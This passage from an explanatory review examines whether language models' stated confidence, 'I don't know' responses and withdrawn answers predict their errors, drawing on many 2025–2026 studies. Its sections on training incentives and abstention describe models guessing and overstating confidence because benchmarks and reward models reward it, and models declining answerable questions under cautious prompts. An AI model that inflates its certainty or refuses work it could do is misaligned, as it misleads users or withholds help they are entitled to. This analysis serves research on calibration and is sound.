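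Rarity explains part of this difference too. With equal-width curves and sensitivity measured at a threshold of 90, failure forecasts this rare would have a ratio of about 8. The remaining factor of ten could reflect an additional advantage for low confidence, but combining models that use the scale differently can also produce such a pattern. Only three of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Fable 5, gave enough middling ratings to check separately. Each has a z-ROC slope of about 0.8 between the thresholds of 80 and 90, which suggests the opposite advantage. These slopes are rough because each model had only 23 to 32 wrong answers, but they are a reason not to treat the combined table as proof that models recognise failure better than success.

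High stated confidence was stronger evidence of a right answer in models that gave it less often. Qwen3.8-Max stated confidence of 90 or more for 78 per cent of its right answers and 16 per cent of its wrong ones, so right answers were about 5 times as likely to get that rating. For GPT-5.6-sol the figures were 99 and 85 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2.

When the folder held only the relevant documents, the agents gave a confidence below 60 to just 2 of 731 answers, and both were right. A user with well-organised documents would therefore hardly ever see the low confidence that was so informative in the fuller folder.

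Marking errors affect the results for high confidence more than those for low confidence. The marking program marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". In a provisional re-marking, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80 or above fell from 72 to about 50 per cent. This would raise the likelihood ratio for success at that threshold from 1.3 to about 1.9, so high confidence is probably better evidence of success than the table indicates, though still weak.

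### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-class scale that Kumaran and colleagues had used before, with no mention of a later decision. In the second, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, knowing an imaginary user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

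The same confidence rating can then predict two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran calculated an AUROC for each and subtracted one from the other:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. The table covers Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without reasoning first. Each model took a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

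| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Verbal confidence, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |

Token probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. Verbal confidence predicted the decision clearly better than correctness, and this gap remained when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the second-phase prompt.

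The gap may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require a separate readiness to commit. If verbal confidence is only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, and the model gives up any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, then confidence would predict very well whether the model keeps an answer, because that decision depends on it directly. It would predict correctness less well because the estimate is noisy.

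To test this, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind the answer and removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could predict. Kumaran argues that if the simpler explanation were right, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. For the ten-class ratings, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that verbal confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

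This test rules out noise that affects only the rating, but it can't distinguish a separate commitment signal from noise that the rating and the decision share. In the simpler explanation, the model compares its noisy confidence with the threshold, so the noise influences the decision as well as the rating. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The distinction makes little difference to a user, because in both cases part of the rating predicts the model's later behaviour and carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

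Kumaran also trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity. Using activity from just after the model had answered and before it saw the second prompt, the classifiers predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. With activity from just before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The decision was largely predictable, then, as soon as the model had answered. Kumaran also took the direction in the activity associated with low verbal confidence, removed what it shared with token probability, and pushed the activity in the remaining direction. This made the model give up more answers, which suggests that the link between stated confidence and the decision is causal.

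Kumaran reports figures only for the whole scale, but they matter to anyone who combines signals. If a model gives its answer a low rating and then declines to stand by it, the second warning adds less information than an independent one would.

### Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) also found that, when a model doesn't reason first, token probability usually ranks answers better, in both English and African languages. It found that asking for confidence can change the answer, too. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, the prompt asking for a confidence rating and the prompt used for token probability produced the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. A rating from one prompt may therefore apply to a different answer from the one the user received.

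Verbal confidence and token probability differ most when a model is unsure. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models got 16 to 29 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions right, and their average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above their token probability on the same questions. The worst cases were questions where the token probabilities were spread over several options, a sign of uncertainty, but the model still expressed high confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends flagging an answer, or generating more answers to compare, when verbal confidence is high but token probability is low.

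The results differed for reasoning models. Kumaran could compare the two signals in seven combinations of reasoning model and test, and verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of them. A reasoning model may resolve uncertainty, or fail to, before it writes the answer, so the probability of the answer token may be close to 100 per cent whether or not the reasoning was sound. The gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness remained, with a median of 0.16 for verbal confidence across 16 combinations.

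The form of the question also matters. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model some scenarios that justified certainty and others that did not. The model consistently expressed certainty when it was justified. When certainty was not justified, the model still expressed it 14 per cent of the time if it could answer in words, 27 per cent if it could abstain, and 80 per cent if it had to choose a number. Assuming it expressed certainty in every scenario that justified it, the likelihood ratios for a claim of certainty are about 7, 3.7 and 1.25. An expression of doubt would be strong evidence that certainty was unjustified in all three forms, because the model hardly ever expressed doubt when certainty was justified. However, recognising whether a scenario justifies certainty is easier than recognising whether a particular answer is wrong.

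### Where stated confidence does better

Stated confidence can work well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to answer 100 TriviaQA questions and state their confidence in each answer. After correction of errors in the benchmark, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Checking whether three more attempts gave the same answer did worse (0.765 and 0.790), partly because one model repeated the same wrong answer every time on four of its nine errors. But the models made only nine and eight errors, and rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved 4 to 9 per cent of the answers across an 80 per cent threshold.

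*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found a similarly high AUROC of about 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano. The model read invented case descriptions and decided whether each patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Nazzal varied how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and whether some of it conflicted or was missing. The model got 101 of 108 cases right, but its average confidence was 78 per cent, so it was underconfident overall.

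The seven errors are too few to estimate an AUROC reliably, and they are not independent. The model was given each description in three differently worded prompts, so the errors came from between three and five descriptions. Five of the errors were on descriptions in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. The model got 4 of its 9 answers on those descriptions right, with an average confidence of 73 per cent.

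Nazzal does not give accuracy by confidence level, but the average confidence for each of the twelve combinations of evidence allows a rough comparison. The model got 20 of 27 answers right in the three combinations with the lowest average confidence, and all 81 right in the other nine. By this rough grouping, high confidence predicted success more reliably than low confidence predicted failure, since most answers in the low-confidence group were right. Individual ratings within each combination could show a different pattern.

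Newer or larger models did not always do better. On the same cases, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and GPT-5 nano had 0.644. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so it has no AUROC. GPT-4.1 nano's M-ratio was 0.31, but Nazzal treats this estimate as exploratory because there were few errors.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a much larger collection, gives a more typical picture. In it, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

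| Subject group | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Applied subjects such as law and medicine ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions, and science and formal reasoning were nearly always the bottom two. The models were least accurate on the applied subjects, so easier questions don't explain the ranking. Cacioli suggests, though the data don't test this, that a professional question often depends on one piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks, whereas a formal problem can lead through plausible steps to a wrong answer.

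The ranking applies to the average over many models and is a poor guide to any one of them. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's pattern across subjects in one half hardly predicted its pattern in the other (median correlation 0.16). A developer who wants to know how far to trust one model's confidence on science questions has to test that model on many such questions.

In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530 and unusually variable confidence because of a software default. The program that extracted confidence ratings found none for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and filled in 50 for each. Without those answers, the AUROC is 0.800, although the remaining answers are not a random sample.

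A higher AUROC also doesn't always mean that a model has become better at recognising its failures. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the 321 questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The newer model got 83 per cent of them right, and its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 per cent of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors, but its confidence was 7.9 points lower on those it repeated. Low confidence became a better warning of failure between the two Claude models, but hardly changed as a warning between the two Gemma models.

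The atlas reports AUROCs rather than accuracy at each confidence level. But Cacioli has released every answer and rating, so other researchers could compare accuracy at the lowest and highest confidence levels for all 33 models.

### Why confidence gathers at the top

In several of these studies, models gave most of their wrong answers with high confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how developers train and score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

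Their argument has two stages, the first of which explains why models make such errors. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce patterns in a huge collection of text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The model can make these errors without being overconfident, and they expect a pretrained model's probabilities to be fairly well calibrated.

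The second stage explains why later training fails to replace these guesses with "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average, so a developer who chooses models by their scores will prefer the one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proposes that tests state a penalty for errors, so that a model can guess only when it is worthwhile.

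Scoring by accuracy alone better explains why models answer too often than why they claim 95 per cent confidence. "I think it was Sugeno" earns the same point as "It was Sugeno", so a model has no reason either to express doubt or to hide it. Something else in training must push confidence up. One candidate is the reward model, a program that rates replies during training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models often give higher ratings to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

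Their experiments support the idea that the problem arises after pretraining. They compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error, calculated from token probabilities, by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error. For Gemma 3 4B, the two changes together raised the error from 0.06 to 0.42. Token probabilities can therefore be overconfident too, even if they often rank answers better than words do.

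Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers, by 18 points when the model gave a percentage and by 27 points when it chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

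One recommended method is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer, which improved calibration without further training. But if this lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, it mainly makes the threshold for a high rating stricter, and each low rating would be weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

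## Reading "I don't know" and withdrawn answers

When a model says "I don't know", it gives no answer to mark, so checking that response requires a forced-answer test. The researcher asks the model each question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without, and marks the forced answers to the questions on which the model abstained.

If the model gets those forced answers right as often as its forced answers in general, its abstentions don't help predict where it would fail. If it gets them right only as often as it would by guessing (25 per cent of the time with four options), its abstentions predict failure about as well as could be expected. Most real results lie between these two levels.

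### GPT-4o with and without the option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option questions, with and without the option to abstain. It got 63.7 per cent right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 13.4 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6 per cent. The answers it still gave were right 69.1 per cent of the time, so abstaining on more than half of the questions raised its accuracy by about 5 points.

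The study does not report how often GPT-4o's forced answers to the 566 abstained questions were right, either in the main text or in the supplement. The published counts imply a figure, however, if the questions it chose to answer were equally accurate in both runs. Let $A$ be forced accuracy on all questions, $r$ the share of all questions answered correctly when abstaining is allowed, and $u$ the share abstained on. Then forced accuracy on the abstained questions is

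$$\frac{A - r}{u} = \frac{0.637 - 0.300}{0.566} \approx 0.60.$$

GPT-4o would therefore have been wrong on about 40 per cent of the questions it declined, compared with 36 per cent of all questions.

This estimate assumes that GPT-4o's forced answers were right 69 per cent of the time on the questions it later chose to answer. If they were right 75 per cent of the time, the figure for the abstained questions would be 55 per cent. Models also sometimes change their answers between runs. When GPT-4o could abstain, the option it preferred, leaving abstention aside, matched its forced answer in 82 per cent of cases. For DeepSeek-V3, the match was 92 per cent on questions it answered but only 67 per cent on those it declined, so forced answers are a less reliable substitute on the declined questions, where they matter most. Kumaran and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers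 could replace the estimate with a count.

The same calculation works for the other three models in the study. The last three columns below are derived from the published counts, under the same assumption.

| Model | Forced accuracy, all questions | Abstained | Forced accuracy, abstained questions | Likelihood ratio for success, answering | Likelihood ratio for failure, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
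| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 60% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 66% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 80B | 66% | 44% | 59% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 50% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

None of these abstentions is strong evidence of failure. Abstaining is more informative than answering for Gemma and Qwen, which abstained on fewer than half of the questions, while the reverse is true for DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Differences in the models' thresholds for abstaining could therefore explain which signal is more informative.

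The prompt probably accounts for much of the abstaining. It told the models to be very careful and to abstain if they did not see a clearly correct answer, adding that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. A model that followed these instructions would need much less doubt to abstain than to predict that it would be wrong.

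GPT-4o's behaviour fits this. Kumaran and colleagues took its token-probability confidence from the forced run, adjusted it to match actual accuracy, and fitted a curve relating it to the chance of abstaining. They report that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent. (Their printed coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone give 56 per cent, so the exact threshold is uncertain.) On either figure, GPT-4o often declined questions that it was more likely to get right than wrong. The equivalent threshold was 74 per cent for DeepSeek, 67 per cent for Qwen and only 38 per cent for Gemma. Gemma was also the only model whose forced answers were wrong about half the time on the questions it declined.

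GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75. If it had abstained on the 566 questions where its confidence was lowest, its forced answers to those questions would have been right about 50 per cent of the time and its remaining answers about 82 per cent, assuming confidence followed bell curves of equal width. But its chance of abstaining fell only gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 percentage points for every 10 points of confidence. Someone with access to the token probabilities could therefore identify unreliable answers better than GPT-4o did by abstaining.

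### Whether low confidence causes abstention

Kumaran and colleagues compared several possible predictors of when GPT-4o would abstain. The model's confidence in the forced run had an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. This is evidence against the idea that abstention is a weak forecast because it has little to do with confidence.

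They then altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They first recorded its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it hardly did, all of which it had answered correctly. The difference in average activity between the two sets gave them a direction, and they pushed the model's activity one way or the other along it on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of these questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

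Steering also provides a second forced-answer test, because it made Gemma answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Gemma's answers were 59.2 per cent accurate when it answered about a third of the questions and 53.7 per cent accurate when it answered 93 per cent of them. If its accuracy on the original third stayed the same, about 51 per cent of the extra answers were right. This is close to the 50 per cent in the table, which came from a different comparison.

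The steering result is weaker evidence about confidence itself than it seems, because the direction Kumaran and colleagues found includes the inclination to abstain. They defined high confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26 per cent to a change in the model's policy. But Gemma abstains when that option has the highest probability, so the 67 per cent attribution is partly true by definition. The predictions from the forced run do not have this problem, because the models had no option to abstain when the researchers measured their confidence.

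Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even though it was a poor guide to correctness. This fits the idea that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether the model's answer was correct. After they controlled for both kinds of confidence, the classifier's remaining signal predicted abstention no better than chance. The test therefore gave no sign that Gemma's "I don't know" draws on further information about whether its answers are wrong.

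### When an extra option invites abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured how often models were right when made to answer questions they had abstained on. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. The models got about 79 per cent right. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5 per cent of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. The researchers then removed the option and asked the models those problems again. The models got 66 per cent of them right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

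An abstention therefore raised the chance of error from about 21 to 34 per cent, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 for failure. The ratio differed greatly between models and problem sets. It works out at about 1.5 for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder set and 4.2 for Gemini on the easier one, though Gemini abstained on only 77 problems there.

Ling and colleagues also estimate how many of the abstentions withheld something the model knew. Suppose it knew the answer to a share $s$ of the abstained problems and guessed the rest. Its forced accuracy would be

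$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) = 0.66,$$

which makes $s$ about 32 per cent. The share ranged from 5 to 67 per cent across the combinations of model and problem set. It would be higher if the models had been confidently wrong about some problems, since the formula treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess.

The wording of the option hardly mattered. "Unknown", "I don't know" and even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" all worked similarly. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the form of abstention. Yet the models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps and, when forced to answer, did worse on the problems they had abstained from, so some of the uncertainty was real.

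When the researchers asked the models to explain their abstentions, 95 to 100 per cent of the explanations were that the problem had no answer, rather than that the model could not find it. Ling and colleagues interpret this as models denying an ability they have. A simpler explanation is that "Unknown" is a legitimate answer to this kind of problem. It means that the premises do not settle the conclusion, and the models chose it for 85 per cent of a separate group of 600 problems where that was true. A model that chose it wrongly may have made a mistake in logic, in which case its "Unknown" would be a type-1 judgement about the premises and not a forecast of failure.

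Results on ordinary multiple-choice questions support this explanation. Adding "Unknown" to four real options lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and no model chose it for more than 7.4 per cent of the questions in any set. On a science or medical question, "Unknown" is not itself a possible answer. The explanation is less convincing for "I don't know", which should describe the model rather than the premises but had the same effect.

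Instruction tuning seems to make small models abstain unnecessarily more often. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, it raised both accuracy and the rate of unnecessary abstention, but in the two largest it raised accuracy with almost no increase in abstention. Results from small models may therefore exaggerate the problem in large ones.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A withdrawn answer is easier to check than an "I don't know", because the model has already given the answer. In the *Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, where 20 models could keep or withdraw each answer, Cacioli measured how selectively they did so with the withdraw delta:

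$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{incorrect}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{correct}).$$

If keeping an answer counts as predicting success, the delta is the type-2 hit rate minus the type-2 false-alarm rate, $H - F$. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points.

Cacioli used three profiles to classify the 20 models. Five models, including four Gemini models, showed blanket confidence, keeping at least 95 per cent of their answers whether or not the answers were right. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed blanket withdrawal. Eight models were selective, with an average delta of at least 15 points over five tasks, and the other six fitted no single profile. The boundaries are conventions, and moving them by 5 points would reclassify nine or ten models.

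Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta, at 39.4 points, but a large part of it came from one task, where its delta was 93.0. Without this task, its average would be about 26 points, if all five tasks count equally. The task included comparing numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100, and Sonnet got about 98 per cent of the 88 items right, making only two errors. Withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones would give a delta of exactly 93.0. In that case, six of the eight withdrawn answers would have been right, so a high delta doesn't mean that any one withdrawn answer is likely to be wrong.

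The delta also depends on a model's criterion. For two equal-width curves with a $d'$ of about 1, the delta is 40 points at a neutral criterion but only 9 when the criterion is so lenient that the model keeps 90 per cent of its errors. A model with blanket confidence may therefore have some ability to recognise its mistakes, even if its choices to keep or withdraw answers hardly show it. Cacioli suggests that such models monitor their answers without acting on the result, but the delta would also be near zero if they did not monitor their answers at all.

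Models can also be badly wrong in choosing to keep an answer. The battery included six learning questions designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that each one was correct.

DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90 per cent of its answers, nearly all of them right. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw on principle. Long reasoning alone can't explain this, because a Qwen model that also reasons at length was one of the five with blanket confidence. Whatever the cause, a withdrawal from DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence of how it responds to the offer to withdraw than of whether its answer is right.

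### "I don't know" inside the model

Models sometimes abstain without being offered the option. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) saw this in some of the six open-weight models they tested, although their prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. They were looking for a pattern in a model's internal activity that could be used to predict whether it was about to answer a question correctly.

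They recorded the activity $h$, a long list of numbers, at the end of each trivia question, before the model had written anything. They then took the average activity for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. The difference between these averages, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$, is what they call the correctness direction. The score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ between the averages:

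$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, typically lower than those of questions it attempted and got wrong. For example, Mistral 7B said it did not know the birth year of Victoria, a member of the German royal family, and this question had one of its lowest scores. If the score measures how likely the model is to succeed, then the model abstained, unprompted, on the questions it was least likely to get right, as a good predictor of failure should.

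Part of this result may come from the method. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted every "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they calculated the averages, so the direction would tend to point away from abstentions even if abstaining were unrelated to the chance of success. Recalculating the direction without those questions would show how much of the effect remains. The researchers also did not force the models to answer when they abstained, so we don't know how often they would have been right. The direction found with trivia worked little better than chance on school mathematics problems, so a low score may mean much less there.

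### Questions that have no answer

The forced-answer test is unnecessary for questions to which any definite answer would be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and mixes them with answerable ones. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events too recent for the model to know about.

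The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured the share of unanswerable questions each one recognised. That share ranged from nearly all on one dataset of known unknowns to almost none on a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training a model to reason lowered its rate of appropriate abstention by 24 per cent on average. Some reasoning models expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite answer.

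When models abstained on these questions, they were usually right to, but they also answered some questions they should have declined. An "I don't know" therefore deserved more trust than a definite answer. Abstentions would be right less often for a user who rarely asks unanswerable questions.

Later models still differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they should not have been able to answer reliably. The questions covered invented people and things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document. Overall scores, which combined restraint with calibration, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Models that held back more often were not reliably better calibrated on the answers they did give.

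One part of that score, restraint, rewards caution too readily. Şenol and colleagues measure it as the share of questions on which a model abstains or hedges, so a correct, unhedged answer about one of the obscure facts lowers it as much as a wrong one. They also report a second score that counts only unhedged wrong answers against the model, but a model that abstained on every question would get full marks on both.

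### Telling a forecast from a policy

A model can change how often it abstains without getting better at telling which questions it should decline. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, showed this with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that abstained on only 47.0 per cent of unanswerable questions. They trained it on a single problem, which asked for the price of a phone call but left out the rate for the first minutes. Ten small updates moved its replies towards those of a copy instructed to abstain if a question was unanswerable. It then abstained on 86.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions in a test that included history and graduate-level science. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement.

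Even before the updates, the model's internal activity contained the information needed to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A classifier that Li and Gu trained on this activity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.957 before the updates and 0.955 afterwards. When the model's reasoning included an explicit statement that something was missing, the model still gave an answer 42.7 per cent of the time before the updates and 4.5 per cent afterwards.

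Its behaviour also looks like a shift in criterion. Abstentions on answerable questions rose from none to 3.2 per cent. If abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as a hit and abstaining on an answerable one as a false alarm, $d'$ is about 2.9 both before and after training. This calculation replaces the original zero false alarms with half of one, as is standard. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3.5 points, about as much as abstentions on them rose, so most of the answers it newly withheld were probably right.

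An abstention predicts failure to the extent that the model would have been wrong more often on the questions it declined than on the ones it answered. By that standard, GPT-4o's abstentions under the cautious prompt mostly reflected a general policy of withholding answers rather than predictions of failure, and DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals reflected such a policy almost entirely. The abstentions on logic problems reflected both. Abstaining on a question with a missing premise is a sound prediction of failure whatever the model's general accuracy, because no definite answer could be right.

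A hospital can tell which kind it is getting by running the forced-answer test twice, once with its usual instructions and once with neutral ones. If the model abstains less often under the neutral instructions, and its forced answers to the questions it still declines are mostly wrong, it can recognise some of its failures. The usual instructions were hiding this by making it decline too many other questions. If the forced answers are about as accurate as the model's answers in general under both sets of instructions, its "I don't know" is no reason to expect a wrong answer.

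## Reading forecasts made before the attempt

A hospital could also ask its model for a forecast before the model starts on a case. This can help the hospital avoid a failed attempt, which matters most when a task is long or mistakes are irreversible.

Before attempting a task, a model must predict how its work will turn out from the task alone, without a finished answer to check for errors.

Models can be less overconfident before they answer than afterward. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which this was true of many models. This fits with what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own.

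### Coding tasks and contracts

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their probability of solving each of the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that failing it later would have very serious consequences. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above the share of tasks it solved. Most still had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning that their forecasts tended to be higher for tasks they solved than for tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROCs, but most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

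In the contract experiment, where a success earns a dollar and a failure costs one, each model saw nine contracts in a row. It learned the result of every contract it accepted and could see the whole history when making each decision. Barkan and colleagues wanted each contract to have a 50 per cent chance of success, so they drew half of them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and half from 193 that all had failed. They used 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting or declining every contract, and 50 cents per contract with perfect forecasts.

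GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, among others, earned far more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, but its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Every model's average forecast remained above 50 per cent, even after it had seen itself fail repeatedly.

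Profit can rise in this way because declining more contracts helps an overconfident model even if it is no better at telling tasks apart. Barkan and colleagues plot acceptance rates and profits, but do not list how often each decision was right. With a base accuracy of 50 per cent, those shares follow from the share of contracts accepted, $q$, and the average profit per contract in dollars, $g$:

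$$\text{accepted contracts that succeed} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2q}, \qquad \text{declined contracts that would have failed} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{2(1-q)}.$$

The table applies this to the invented model with two equal-width curves and a $d'$ of about 1.03.

| Criterion | Contracts accepted | Accepted contracts that succeed | Declined contracts that would have failed | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
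| Very lenient | 94% | 52% | 91% | 4 cents |
| Lenient | 75% | 60% | 80% | 15 cents |
| Neutral | 50% | 70% | 70% | 20 cents |

As the criterion for accepting a contract becomes stricter, profit rises more than fourfold, but a declined contract becomes a weaker sign of failure. Once Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting half of the contracts, its decisions to accept and its decisions to decline must have been right equally often. For example, if it was earning 15 cents per contract, both were right 65 per cent of the time.

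The models' decisions were consistent with their own forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also used the thresholds to estimate how much value each model's decisions placed on money. At the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so

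$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value of having earned $w$ dollars so far. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only if it puts its chances at 70 per cent or more. If $u(0)$ is 0 and $u(1)$ is 1, then $u(-1)$ is about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. That partly made up for their overconfidence, since a forecast of 70 per cent may mean a real chance of only 50.

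However, the prompt included instructions to decline any contract on which the models were not confident, and to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence. Some of the apparent risk aversion may therefore have come from following these instructions, as with the cautious prompt that made GPT-4o abstain so often. The models also wrote their forecast just before their decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent.

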